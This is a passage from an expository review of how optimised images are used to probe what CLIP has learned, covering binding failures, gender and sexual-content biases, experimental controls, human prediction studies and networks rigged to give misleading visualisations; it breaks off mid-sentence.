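A trained decoder can produce many matching images without a new optimisation for each. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator to turn a CLIP image embedding into a picture. They call the system unCLIP, and OpenAI first released a version of it as DALL-E 2. The decoder adds randomness, so it can produce many pictures from one embedding. Ramesh and colleagues reason that the embedding contained what these pictures share but not what varies between them. In their variations of a surreal painting, for example, the clock and the style remained while less essential details changed.

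Ramesh and colleagues also decoded the embedding of an apple with an "iPod" label. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98 per cent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 per cent, yet the decoder usually produced apples and never produced an iPod. This suggests that the embedding still represents the apple even when the label determines the classification. In other examples, the decoder swapped the colours of two objects. They suspect that CLIP's embedding doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. If so, a red cube on a blue one and a blue cube on a red one have almost the same embedding, and a search for either could return the other.

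For a phrase, unCLIP samples twice. If y is the caption, z an image embedding and x a picture, then

P(x | y) = P(z | y) · P(x | z, y)

A separate network, the prior, samples z from the first factor, and the decoder samples x from the second. Different values of z can represent the bird and the machine, and different pictures generated from the same z show which details the embedding doesn't specify.

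However, features that stay the same across the pictures may come from the decoder rather than the embedding. If the decoder learned from photos in which dogs usually stand on grass, it may add grass to every dog even when nothing in the embedding indicates grass. It may also fail to use information that the embedding does contain. Ramesh and colleagues attribute missing detail in complex scenes partly to the decoder, which first generates images at only 64 by 64 pixels. Encoding each picture again shows whether it matches the original embedding, but not how many other matching images the decoder never produces.

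Li, Zhao and colleagues use such a decoder to reduce the number of matches. They freeze it and retrain CLIP's image encoder so that the decoder can reconstruct photos more accurately from the new embeddings. The retrained encoder is considerably better at distinguishing image pairs that CLIP embeds close together. An image optimised with it should therefore have fewer arbitrary visible details but, as with robust encoders, it would show what the retrained model associates with the phrase, not what the original CLIP does.

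## What the images have shown about learned concepts

Many images can match the same phrase, so a result counted over a hundred runs deserves more weight than a single picture. Most findings about CLIP come from Kazemi and colleagues. They made 100 images per phrase to study gender and sexual content, but relied on examples for their other findings. They optimised most of their images using a ViT-B/16 model, with random transformations and two penalties.

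### Combining familiar things

For "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals", the search returned a picture that Kazemi and colleagues say captures the meaning perfectly. Their other phrases include a floating castle held up by balloons, a tortoise dressed as a wizard and a snail made of harp. Photos of such things are rare or don't exist, so CLIP probably didn't learn each combination as a whole. Several other CLIP models also produced blended pictures for a phrase about an astronaut who discovers an ancient artefact on an alien planet.

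The images suggest that CLIP can score a new combination of concepts it has learned separately. They are weaker evidence that the score depends on how the phrase relates those concepts. An image with a panda, a white coat and some flasks contains everything the phrase mentions, and it might score well even if the panda ignored the flasks. Testing whether CLIP uses these relations requires phrases whose meaning changes when their words are reordered.

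### The dog and the kitten

Kazemi and colleagues describe the image optimised for "a big dog chasing a small kitten" as a big kitten chasing a small dog. They conclude that CLIP treats the phrase more like a set of words than a sentence. They list a second failure, for a phrase describing a female mannequin in a black leather jacket and a gold pleated skirt.

They don't report how often the reversal occurs. If CLIP's score didn't depend on which animal is big, some runs would show the correct sizes and others would reverse them, so we can learn little from one picture of either kind. Tests with ordinary photos give better evidence.

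Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, asked models to choose between a correct caption and one with its parts swapped. For a photo of a crouching cat and an open door, for example, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouching door. CLIP chose correctly in 62 per cent of 28,748 cases of this kind, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did about as badly with relations, scoring 56 per cent on spatial ones, such as which thing is behind the other, and 61 per cent on verbs, such as whether the horse is eating the grass or the grass is eating the horse.

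Most of the models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested matched photos to captions almost as accurately when the words were shuffled. CLIP still isn't quite a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, because its score of 62 per cent is above chance.

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 images, each with photos of two different fruits or vegetables side by side. They had CLIP complete sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. CLIP was almost always right when the image contained a single object, but did worse than random guessing when there were two. About 80 per cent of the time, it chose the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon beside an aubergine.

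Their explanation is that the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow fruit, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" because "purple" also accounts for the aubergine. They tested this with unnaturally coloured objects, such as a red lemon and a green aubergine. CLIP then chose the two colours about equally often, so it had registered both but not which object had which.

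This fits the reversed picture well, because an image with a dog, a kitten, a chase, something big and something small includes everything in the phrase, whichever animal is big.

### How much the two phrases differ for CLIP

The effect on text inversion is easy to express. Let c be a caption and c′ the same caption with its attributes exchanged. For an image x, the lead of the right caption is

M = V(x) · T(c) − V(x) · T(c′)

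where all embeddings have length 1. If the text encoder simply added up one vector per word, T(c) and T(c′) would be identical and M would be zero for every image. No amount of optimisation could then make the dog big on purpose.

Real text encoders respond to word order, but M cannot exceed the distance between the two text embeddings, ‖T(c) − T(c′)‖. If the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, that distance is 0.2, and even an image that matched the first caption perfectly would score 0.98 against the second. Optimising for one caption therefore changes the image in almost the same direction as optimising for the other.

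This limit comes from *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026), where "binding" means keeping each attribute with its object. Lo compared the distances with the accuracy of 14 models on SugarCrepe, which tests whether models can tell correct captions from slightly altered ones. The categories with the smallest average distances were the hardest, with a correlation of 0.99. This correlation is between category averages, so it may not predict the result for a particular phrase. But the distance takes only two runs of the text encoder to compute, and a very small one is a warning not to expect the optimised image to reflect the word order.

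Lo also offers an explanation of why training leaves the problem in place. The loss rewards binding only when a wrong caption contains the same words as the right one, and that hardly ever happens with captions from the web. In a simplified loss with one wrong caption at a time, a model that ignores which attribute belongs to which object loses at most about

(π + π′) log 2

compared with one that keeps track of it. Here π is the share of comparisons in which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and π′ the share in which it has the same words by coincidence. If they add up to one comparison in 10,000, the model gives up about 0.00007, whereas guessing on every comparison costs 0.69. CLIP compares each image with 32,767 wrong captions at once, so the exact figure doesn't carry over, but the incentive is still likely to be small.

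### The encoders contain more than the score uses

The strongest reply to the bag-of-words view is *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025). The paper confirmed that CLIP does little better than chance at choosing which of two captions matches an image of two objects. The researchers then tested each encoder separately, using computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes. They trained a linear classifier to identify the colour of a particular shape, such as the cube, from the embedding alone. With eight possible colours, it was right 96 per cent of the time for images and 100 per cent for texts.

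The same kind of classifier still reached 85 per cent for texts, but only 66 per cent for images, on encoders trained to record which colours were present without linking them to shapes. The figure for texts is therefore weaker evidence that CLIP links colours to shapes than the image encoder's 96 per cent.

If both embeddings contain this information, the failure must arise when CLIP compares them. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by multiplying each text embedding by a table of weights, A, and leaving both encoders unchanged:

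score = V(x) · A T(p)

Training A on captions with exchanged attributes raised its accuracy on the coloured shapes from 58 to 95 per cent. The gain on real photos was smaller. In SugarCrepe's swap category, for example, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 per cent.

The reversed kitten is therefore evidence about CLIP's score, which compares T(p) and V(x) directly, and not about what either encoder can represent. A search that used A T(p) as its target could test this distinction. If the dog then came out big in most runs, the image encoder must already encode which animal is big.

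*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) accepts that binding works within each encoder and attributes the failure between them to the complexity of the rules by which concepts combine into objects. It also notes that CLIP still has difficulty binding concepts in combinations it hasn't seen. Text inversion is often used on phrases that describe such combinations, so its failures may make CLIP look worse than it is on everyday captions.

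Some errors may have nothing to do with combining concepts. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, broke long captions into simple statements, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", and checked whether models preferred each one to a false version. They compared how often a model got every statement right with its accuracy on the whole caption. For captions with objects, attributes and relations, accuracy on the whole caption was only 0.8 percentage points lower for an OpenCLIP model and 2.6 points lower for SigLIP 2. The gap was much larger for some simpler captions, reaching 17.6 points for OpenCLIP on those with objects and relations but no attributes.

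Each additional attribute also lowered accuracy on attributes by between 2.4 and 4.1 points in all seven models tested. The phrase about the mannequin mentions two garments, two colours, a material and pleats, so its picture could be wrong simply because the phrase includes so many details.

Newer models do better but haven't solved the problem. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that models trained with SigLIP's loss consistently beat those trained with CLIP's but still failed to bind attributes correctly. Differences in training data may also have contributed to the gap. If OpenAI's 2021 model produces a reversed picture, newer models may not do the same.

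### Gender

For gender, Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images per phrase from different starting noise and had a second CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, sort them into "man" and "woman". None of these phrases mentions gender:

| Phrase | Sorted as women, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 100 |
| A kindergarten teacher in the colorful classroom | 100 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 100 |
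| A mechanic in the busy auto repair shop | 3 |
| A firefighter at the scene of a blazing fire | 1 |
| A construction worker at a bustling construction site | 1 |
| A successful student in university | 2 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 |

The other 98 images of the successful student were sorted as men. CLIP may default to a man unless the phrase suggests a woman. People with low-paying jobs and criminals, in the last two rows, also came out as men, which is evidence against a specific association between success and men. Testing phrases such as "a person" or "a student in university" would show how strong the default is. The occupations are more informative, because the results for nurses and mechanics differ so sharply.

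The sorting model probably learned from similar captions, so it may share the bias being measured. If an optimised image shows a blurred figure in a nurse's uniform, the sorter could label the figure "woman" because of the uniform alone.

In a control where the phrase specified a male nurse, the sorter labelled all 100 images as men, so it doesn't label every nurse a woman. But those images may contain clear signs of gender, such as a beard, that the images for the neutral phrase lack. People who didn't know the phrases could check the sorter's labels by sorting the neutral images themselves, with "unclear" as a third option.

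The counts also exaggerate small preferences. If the best image with a man scores 0.402 for some phrase and the best image with a woman scores 0.400, a search that always found the best image would return a man every time, although CLIP barely distinguishes the two. A count of 98 out of 100 therefore shows the direction of the model's preference under this procedure but not its size. Kazemi and colleagues caution that what they see when using CLIP to generate images may not appear in its ordinary uses.

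### Sexual content

The same researchers used the names of nine celebrities as phrases and ran the resulting images through the safety checker of Stable Diffusion, a filter for sexual content. They repeated this with three models that all have the ViT-B/16 design but learned from different data. The table shows how many images out of 100 the checker flagged per name:

| Training data | Five women: range | Average | Four men: range | Average |
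|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undisclosed data | 9–94 | 66.2 | 7–22 | 14.0 |
| LAION-2B | 6–43 | 17.2 | 1–25 | 10.5 |
| LAION-400M | 20–53 | 36.8 | 3–19 | 11.0 |

With OpenAI's model, four of the five women's names had at least 60 flags, while no man's had more than 22. The model trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs from the web, had fewer flags than OpenAI's for eight of the nine names. The exception was a man's name, which had 25 flags instead of 9. The model trained on LAION-400M, a smaller open collection of about 400 million pairs from the web, had more flags than the LAION-2B model for eight of the nine names.

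Nine names are too few to say much about celebrities in general, and Kazemi and colleagues don't report how often the checker is wrong about optimised images, which differ from the pictures it was built to screen. Such errors could explain the difference between women and men only if the checker made more false alarms for women's faces or bodies, which is possible but would need testing.

Comparing the text embeddings of four names with those of 11,913 words, without any optimisation, supports the finding. For the woman whose name had 94 flags, the closest words included many sexual ones. The lists for two male actors contained swear words but far fewer sexual terms. Some coarse words were bound to appear because about 1,900 of the words came from lists of obscenities and body parts, so the contrast between the names matters more than their presence.

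Several sexual words were also among the 200 closest to an ordinary photo of the same woman in CLIP's embedding space, so the association is less likely to be a product of the search.

Many of the images for "A successful female student in university", a phrase that names no one, also contained bras or partial nudity. Kazemi and colleagues noticed this while looking through the images but give no count.

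### Emotions, faces and paintings

The evidence on emotions is limited to example pictures. The image for "an interested person" had enlarged ears, which Kazemi and colleagues read as a sign of attentive listening. The interpretation is appealing, but they made it after seeing the picture, and optimised faces often have distorted parts. Enlarged ears would be stronger evidence if they appeared in most runs for "interested" and few for "bored".

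They also suggest that the model conveys movement through blur, because the image for "A person jumping in a park" showed a blurred figure. Photos of people jumping are often blurred, so CLIP could well have learned this. However, a smoothness penalty also blurs images. Comparing the image with one for a person standing in the same park would help show which explanation is right.

Other evidence also suggests that CLIP represents emotions. OpenAI found single neurons in the model that respond to emotions, and others that respond to particular famous people. An optimised image could therefore plausibly show an emotion, but these findings don't confirm what the ears mean.

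Names give clearer results. Kazemi and colleagues report that their images for celebrity names are completely recognisable, and that one actor known for action films even looked fit. Croce and colleagues obtained images of public figures and famous paintings from their robust encoders, and say CLIP has memorised these subjects.

"Memorised" can mean that CLIP learned what a subject looks like or that it stored a particular photo. A famous painting appears on the web in thousands of nearly identical copies, so a model that learns what the painting looks like will produce something close to each of them, even if it hasn't stored any one photo. A person's face appears in many different photos, and a likeness may combine features from all of them. The published portraits don't establish that CLIP memorised a particular photo. To show that, an optimised image would have to reproduce details that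 only that photo contains, such as an unusual background.

### Negated and abstract phrases

D'Orazio and colleagues tried phrases with no obvious subject for an image. Five were negations, such as "This is not a photo of a dog" and "This is not a photo of food", and five were abstract, such as "A structure with impossible geometry" and "An object without any definable attributes". They present the results as a way to see how CLIP interprets unusual texts, but they publish only the pictures, without describing them or counting how many contain the negated thing.

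*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises earlier work in which CLIP-type models handled negation unreliably. If "not" hardly changes the text embedding, an image optimised to match "This is not a photo of a dog" will tend to show a dog.

A dog in the image for "not a dog" would still be hard to interpret. People seldom write captions about what a photo doesn't show, and when they do, it is often because someone might expect to see it. For example, "not a dog" could easily be the caption of a wolf photo. A model that had learned this pattern might match the phrase with a dog-like animal even if it handled "not" correctly.

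The method can also introduce the dog, because the full version starts from a retrieved picture, and the closest caption to "This is not a photo of a dog" probably mentions a dog. D'Orazio and colleagues also show results from the version without retrieval, which are better evidence, especially when compared with pictures made the same way for "This is a photo of a dog".

The abstract phrases have a different problem because almost no image would count as a wrong answer. Any strange shape could be "an abstract and unrecognizable object". CLIP's performance on photos also suggests that abstract phrases are weak targets. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites a study in which CLIP ranked the right image first about five times less often for conceptual queries than for caption-like ones. Because abstract phrases are so weakly linked to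 photos, the starting point and the image prior probably determine more of the picture.

### The size of the training set

Kazemi and colleagues also compared three CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders. OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, gave visibly better pictures than the other two, which were trained on public datasets of 12 million and 15 million pairs. The researchers suggest that picture quality depends closely on the amount of training data, and that this may also be why CLIP gives better pictures than classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has about a million photos.

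The comparison relies on a few examples viewed side by side. It also doesn't isolate the effect of collection size, because the three collections come from different sources and cover different subjects. Training one model on a whole collection and others on random subsets of it would remove those differences. A poor picture could mean that a smaller model has learned less about the subject, or that it has learned the subject but responds more strongly to adversarial patterns.

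### Inferring the training data from the pictures

Optimised images allow some safe inferences about CLIP's undisclosed training data. Both encoders started from random weights, so a link between a name and a face can only have come from the training pairs. If people who haven't seen the phrase recognise the person in an optimised image, the data almost certainly contained pictures of that person with the name in the caption. This doesn't show how many such pictures there were, where they came from or whether a given photo was among them.

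Kazemi and colleagues infer from the flagged images that the data likely contained a considerable amount of sexual material. The nearby sexual words make this plausible, but the flagged images don't establish that the data contained sexual pictures of the women whose names produced them. CLIP can combine a panda with a laboratory even if no training image shows them together, and it could combine a woman's face with nudity in the same way. The association might come from pictures of other women, or from captions that use similar names.

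Inferring proportions in the training data is harder still. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, worked in the opposite direction, from open training data to model bias. They detected people throughout LAION-400M and used a classifier to label the perceived gender of almost 200 million of them. They then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories of people. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP models trained on the collection.

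This supports the view that the nurse and mechanic pictures largely reflect the training data. But we can't estimate the share of female nurses in the data from the 100 female nurses in the pictures, because the counts don't explain a substantial part of the bias and the search turns even a small preference into a nearly unanimous result. The labels also come from a classifier that sorted people by appearance, so they may not match how those people identify.

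Ranking datasets by these images can be misleading, because a dataset that does better on one measure may do worse on another. Images made with the model trained on LAION-2B received fewer sexual-content flags than those made with the model trained on LAION-400M. But Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies that found more bias with LAION-2B, including a stronger tendency to label Black and Latino men as criminals. The two models may also differ in how they were trained, not only in their data.

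Failed pictures are even weaker evidence about the training data. OpenAI could find no neuron for San Francisco, although the model could often recognise photos taken there and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. The model had learned about the city in a form that visualising neurons didn't reveal. Text inversion can also miss what a model has learned, so a phrase that produces only a vague picture may still have had many matching photos in the training data.

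## How to test what an optimised image seems to show

Kazemi and colleagues report that optimising images for "A beautiful landscape" produced sexual imagery. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged the results of three runs, each with different starting noise. It also flagged images for "The map of the African continent" and "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research". These cases are harder to explain than the flagged images for celebrity names, because the phrases have nothing to do with anyone's body.

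The researchers first suspected that the phrase lay close to sexual words in CLIP's embedding space. But when they compared the phrase with the word list they had used for the celebrity names, the 20 closest words were all harmless, such as "scenic", "mountains" and "paradise". They then looked up the 20 words closest to the optimised image, and nearly all were crude insults, including ethnic slurs.

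CLIP may have learned to associate landscapes with sexual content in a way the first list doesn't show. Or the search may have found an adversarial pattern that happens to raise the image's similarity to offensive words.

### Weighing the landscape case

An adversarial pattern better explains the second word list. The search optimised the image to match "A beautiful landscape", yet "landscape" isn't among the 20 words closest to the image. Nine of the 20 entries contain "head", and few describe a naked body. When Kazemi and colleagues looked up the words closest to an ordinary photo of an actress, the first few included "eyes", "lips" and "actress". The method seems to identify the subject of a real photo but not of this optimised image.

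Rare insults may be especially likely to match an optimised image by accident. Captions seldom contain them, so CLIP has had few examples from which to learn sensible embeddings for them. They also resemble each other in spelling and use, so an image that lands near one will probably be near many, and a list of twenty offensive words could result from a single coincidence.

The safety checker isn't independent evidence either. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from its code how it operates. It encodes the image with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model and compares the embedding with those of 17 terms cⱼ, such as "nude" and "explicit content". It flags the image if

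cos(V(x), T(cⱼ)) > θⱼ for at least one j

The thresholds θⱼ lie between 0.18 and 0.22 and drop slightly for images that resemble one of three phrases for children. The landscape images came from another OpenAI CLIP model, so a pattern that exploits a weakness of both models could trigger a flag without showing any nudity. The thresholds are also low, given that random noise scored up to 0.18 against artwork titles in tests by Freiberger and colleagues, although scores from different models aren't strictly comparable.

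Rando and colleagues found false alarms without much searching. The checker matched two abstract images with "nude". It also blocked 8 of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" replaced him in the prompt. They didn't measure how common false alarms are.

Some evidence suggests that the images aren't just adversarial patterns that fool the checker. Such patterns wouldn't normally look sexual to people, but Kazemi and colleagues themselves describe the images as sexual. The checker also flagged only 7 of 100 images optimised to match one celebrity's name. If the false-alarm rate were 7 per cent, the chance of three false alarms in three runs would be 0.07³, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the researchers made only three runs and that landscapes cause false alarms as rarely as that celebrity's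 face, and neither is certain.

Harmless words can also link a phrase to sexual content indirectly. "Beautiful", "gorgeous", "pretty" and "stunning" are among the 20 words closest to the phrase, and all four are close to the photo of the actress. CLIP could connect "beautiful" with women, and women with sexual content, even if no sexual word is close to the phrase. But this wouldn't explain the map or the scientist.

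A third explanation is that the search tends to produce body-like shapes whatever the phrase. A smoothness penalty favours soft curves, and random colour changes can leave colours far from those of a real landscape. The images would then look sexual to people, but the phrase would have little to do with it. Three tests could separate the explanations:

| Test | Learned association | Adversarial pattern | Shapes from the search |
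|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't know the phrase describe the images | Many mention nudity | Few mention nudity | Many mention nudity |
| The checker screens 100 images for each of several unrelated phrases | Few flags | Few or many flags | Many flags |
| CLIP scores landscape photos with a clothed or a nude hiker against the phrase | The nude version scores higher | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

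The hiker test matters most to someone who uses CLIP on photos. If the nude and clothed versions score about the same, the flagged images are a poor guide to how CLIP ranks real landscapes, whatever caused them.

With a model trained on open data, researchers could also look for the cause directly by checking how often captions containing "beautiful landscape" accompany sexual images, and comparing that rate with the rate for captions containing "beautiful building".

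### Separating the phrase from the search

The easiest check is to repeat the search from different starting points. If a phrase gets no flags in 100 runs, its true rate of flags is probably below 3 per cent. Repetition can rule out an unusual starting point as the cause of a result, but it can't rule out a pattern that the search finds every time.

Control phrases work best when they change one word at a time. If the image for "A beautiful landscape" contains flags, it can be compared with images for "A dull landscape" and "A beautiful building". If flags appear only for phrases with "beautiful", the adjective is the more likely cause. A phrase such as "A photo" would show how many flags the procedure produces when the phrase specifies almost no subject.

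Image inversion provides a control because the experimenter knows what the original images show. An experimenter could take 100 landscape photos without people, use their embeddings as targets, and run the same search with the same penalties and transformations. Any nudity in the results must then come from the search or from information that the embeddings fail to preserve. Text inversion can't provide this check because a phrase has no single correct picture.

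Changing the image prior tests whether a feature depends on one kind of constraint. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, measured how much the prior can matter. They used CLIP to encode 100 ImageNet photos and tried to reconstruct each photo from its embedding in three ways. The comparison uses structural similarity, which measures how well two images agree in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images:

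| What the search adjusts | Average structural similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.11 |
| Input of a trained image decoder | 0.33 |
| Input of a full diffusion model | 0.50 |

A diffusion model generates an image from noise step by step. All three rows used the same encoder, so a poor picture from a pixel search doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information.

However, a strong prior can itself supply what the image seems to show. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed photos from late layers of three image classifiers. Without help, the structural similarity to the originals was 0.02 to 0.03. When they gave the diffusion model a short description of the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow", it rose to between 0.54 and 0.59. Much of the improvement must have come from what the diffusion model had learned about skies and snow.

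For text inversion, the second prior should contain as little information as possible about the phrase. Comparing an image optimised as layers of pixels with one produced by a small network that starts from random weights is a better test than comparing images from two generators trained on similar photos. If both generators put bodies in landscapes, they may have learned this from the same websites.

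### Choosing a judge

Scoring an optimised image with an encoder that wasn't used to optimise it can show whether the image exploits a quirk of one set of weights. A high score is stronger evidence the more the second encoder differs from the first in training data, loss and architecture. A second OpenAI CLIP model, like the one that sorted the images in the gender study, is convenient but closely related. For nudity, a detector trained on labelled photos without CLIP would be better.

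Agreement between encoders doesn't prove that people would see what the phrase describes in an image. Crawford and colleagues found that larger adversarial changes usually affected separately trained networks too, at least when those networks had learned from the same data. Testing what people see requires human judges who don't know the phrase. They could try to pick it from a list that also contains nine similar phrases, so that guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

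Using a language model to name what the images show, as Wybitul and colleagues did with GPT-5, is cheaper than using people. But the model may recognise pictures that people can't, so it can't replace human viewers when the question is what people see.

### Training a model on its own optimised images

If an optimised image captures something the model uses to recognise an object, training on that image might improve the model's performance on real photos. Barbano and colleagues tested this with three unfamiliar objects: a moongate, a gyroscope and a tonometer (an instrument that measures pressure in the eye). Their procedure had four steps:

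1. A language model wrote a description of the object without its name. For the moongate, it described a perfectly circular archway set into a wall.
2. They optimised ten images to match the description, using 5,000 steps for each.
3. They added the object's name to the description and trained the image encoder for one pass through the ten images, keeping the text encoder fixed.
4. They tested the model on real photos of the object, which it hadn't seen in training, and on ImageNet to see what it had forgotten.

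The results for one of the five learning rates they tried were:

| Model | Object | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ImageNet before | ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Moongate | 0% | 60% | 58.1% | 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Tonometer | 50% | 80% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Gyroscope | 90% | 100% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Moongate | 79% | 100% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
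| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Tonometer | 32% | 79% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Gyroscope | 90% | 100% | 70.8% | 70.4% |

With a higher learning rate, the smaller model recognised every moongate, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent. The paper reports only ten test photos per object, although some of the larger model's percentages fit 19 photos better (78.95 per cent is 15 out of 19). With so few photos, a single one can change a result by 5 or 10 points.

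The gains suggest that the encoder can use something the optimised images share with real photos, but they don't show that it is the visible archway. The ten moongate images could train the encoder through patterns that people can't see, as with the mislabelled photos that Ilyas and colleagues used for training.

Barbano and colleagues raise this possibility and ask whether the images would also help to train a different model from scratch or only work with the model that produced them. Another test would be to have people redraw the images, keeping the arch but not the fine pattern. If training on the drawings worked just as well, the visible content would be enough.

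The CLIP experiments also need a control that pairs the same captions with images of pure noise. The researchers ran a similar control on ViLT, which processes image and text in one network, but they trained it to fill in missing words instead of matching images with texts. At one learning rate, training with noise images raised accuracy on gyroscopes from 50 to 60 per cent, while training with optimised images left it at 50. The difference is one photo, but it shows that accuracy can rise slightly even when the training images are pure noise.

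Accuracy on one object can also rise because the model applies that object's name to other things. A model that labelled every archway a moongate would label every real moongate correctly. The ImageNet score might not reveal this, because "moongate" isn't an ImageNet class.

Something similar happened when Barbano and colleagues taught CLIP about five conditions in chest X-rays. The larger model's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 92.5 per cent on pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) but fell from 59.5 to 4 per cent on atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). Accuracy over all five conditions rose only from 22.4 to 25.9 per cent, where guessing would give 20. Reporting only pleural effusion would have made the training look very successful. The moongate work lacks a test on photos of other round openings and stone arches.

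### What people can predict from optimised images

A good explanation of a model should help people predict what it does. The most careful tests of this concern feature visualisation in an image classifier called InceptionV1, not images optimised to match a phrase. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes one of these tests. Ten people saw nine images that strongly activated one of the network's channels of neurons and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photos would activate it more.

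In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that optimised images show what makes a unit respond. Crowd workers saw two copies of a photo, each with a different part hidden by a plain square in the average colour of the pixels it covered. They had to choose the copy that would still activate the unit strongly. Each condition had results from 50 workers.

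| Images shown as a guide | Choosing between two photos | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Real photos with strong responses | 92% | About 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

In the first study, real photos also led to faster and more confident answers. With one guide image instead of 18, accuracy was 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for photos. Experts did no better than laypeople, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why the optimised images helped less.

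The second study weakens the argument from the dumbbell and the arm, at least for this method. If optimisation separates causes from things that merely accompany them, optimised images should have helped people more than photos did, but they gave only a small advantage over no images. People could have scored 63 per cent by choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible.

One defence of feature visualisation is that optimised images are more precise because they don't have to look natural. Borowski and colleagues answer that this precision didn't help people predict responses to natural photos, which is what most users want to understand. This is convincing for everyday use, but less so for someone looking for a model's weaknesses, who may care most about images that no camera would produce.

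Another reply is that people should view optimised images and photos together. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a mix of four optimised images and five photos, which worked about as well as either kind alone. The best-supported reply is that the method has improved, as Fel and colleagues' test of MACO pictures suggests.

Borowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their study tests only one use of such images, predicting responses, and not others such as comparing networks. They chose photos that produced extremely strong or weak responses to make the task as easy as possible. With less extreme photos, accuracy would probably be lower for both kinds of guide.

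These percentages don't carry over directly to phrases. A participant who has to interpret a hidden unit starts with no idea what it responds to, but someone who knows that the phrase is "a bowl of soup" can already guess which of two photos CLIP will score higher. A study of text inversion would need to show that the images add something to the phrase. It could use pairs of photos that fit the phrase equally well to a person, such as two nurses in different rooms, and give the task to three groups:

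- people who see only the phrase
- people who also see optimised images
- people who also see the real photos that CLIP scores highest

The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂, each group must give about

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where 7.85 allows a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. For accuracies of 65 and 70 per cent, that is about 1,400 answers per group, assuming that the answers are independent.

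### Networks altered to show misleading pictures

Even a picture that seems clear to everyone can be unrelated to what a network does with photos. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building such networks. One method combines three signals. F is a unit that responds to feathers, D is a unit that responds to doughnuts, and E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a feature visualisation search. A new unit then computes

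A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photo, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During the search, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. If F is 8 and D is 2, the unit outputs 8 for a photo and 2 during the search. It therefore responds to feathers in photos, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues changed every visualisation in the last layer of InceptionV1, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They added a classifier that distinguished photos from images produced during optimisation, and it was right 99.49 per cent of the time. The two can be told apart because the optimisation starts from noise and passes through images that never look like photos. A variant of the method made the visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*.

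Their other method doesn't need a classifier, but relies on optimised images producing much stronger responses than photos do. They added units that output nothing below a certain level of response, so the units never affect how the network processes photos but dominate the search. In a ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualisations in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

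CLIP has the same kind of gap, since the optimised noise images for artwork titles scored far higher than the artworks. A supplier could add a detector to an image encoder so that it outputs normal embeddings for photos and harmless ones while an image is being optimised. An auditor who relied only on text inversion might then see innocent pictures for every phrase. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether such deception will become realistic. In their scenario, the deceiver can change the model in any way but can't control the visualisation's settings or random starting point. An auditor could make the deception harder by starting from photos, changing the prior or inspecting the code.

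Visualisations can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. The same researchers argue that if a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photos of cats. They compared the two layer by layer in an ordinary network and found that it mostly processes visualisations along different paths from photos.

An experimenter could apply this check to text inversion without asking anyone to judge the images. For each layer of the image encoder, let r_same be the average similarity between the responses to two photos of the subject, r_other the average between a photo of the subject and a photo of something else, and r_opt the average between an optimised image and a photo of the subject. Then

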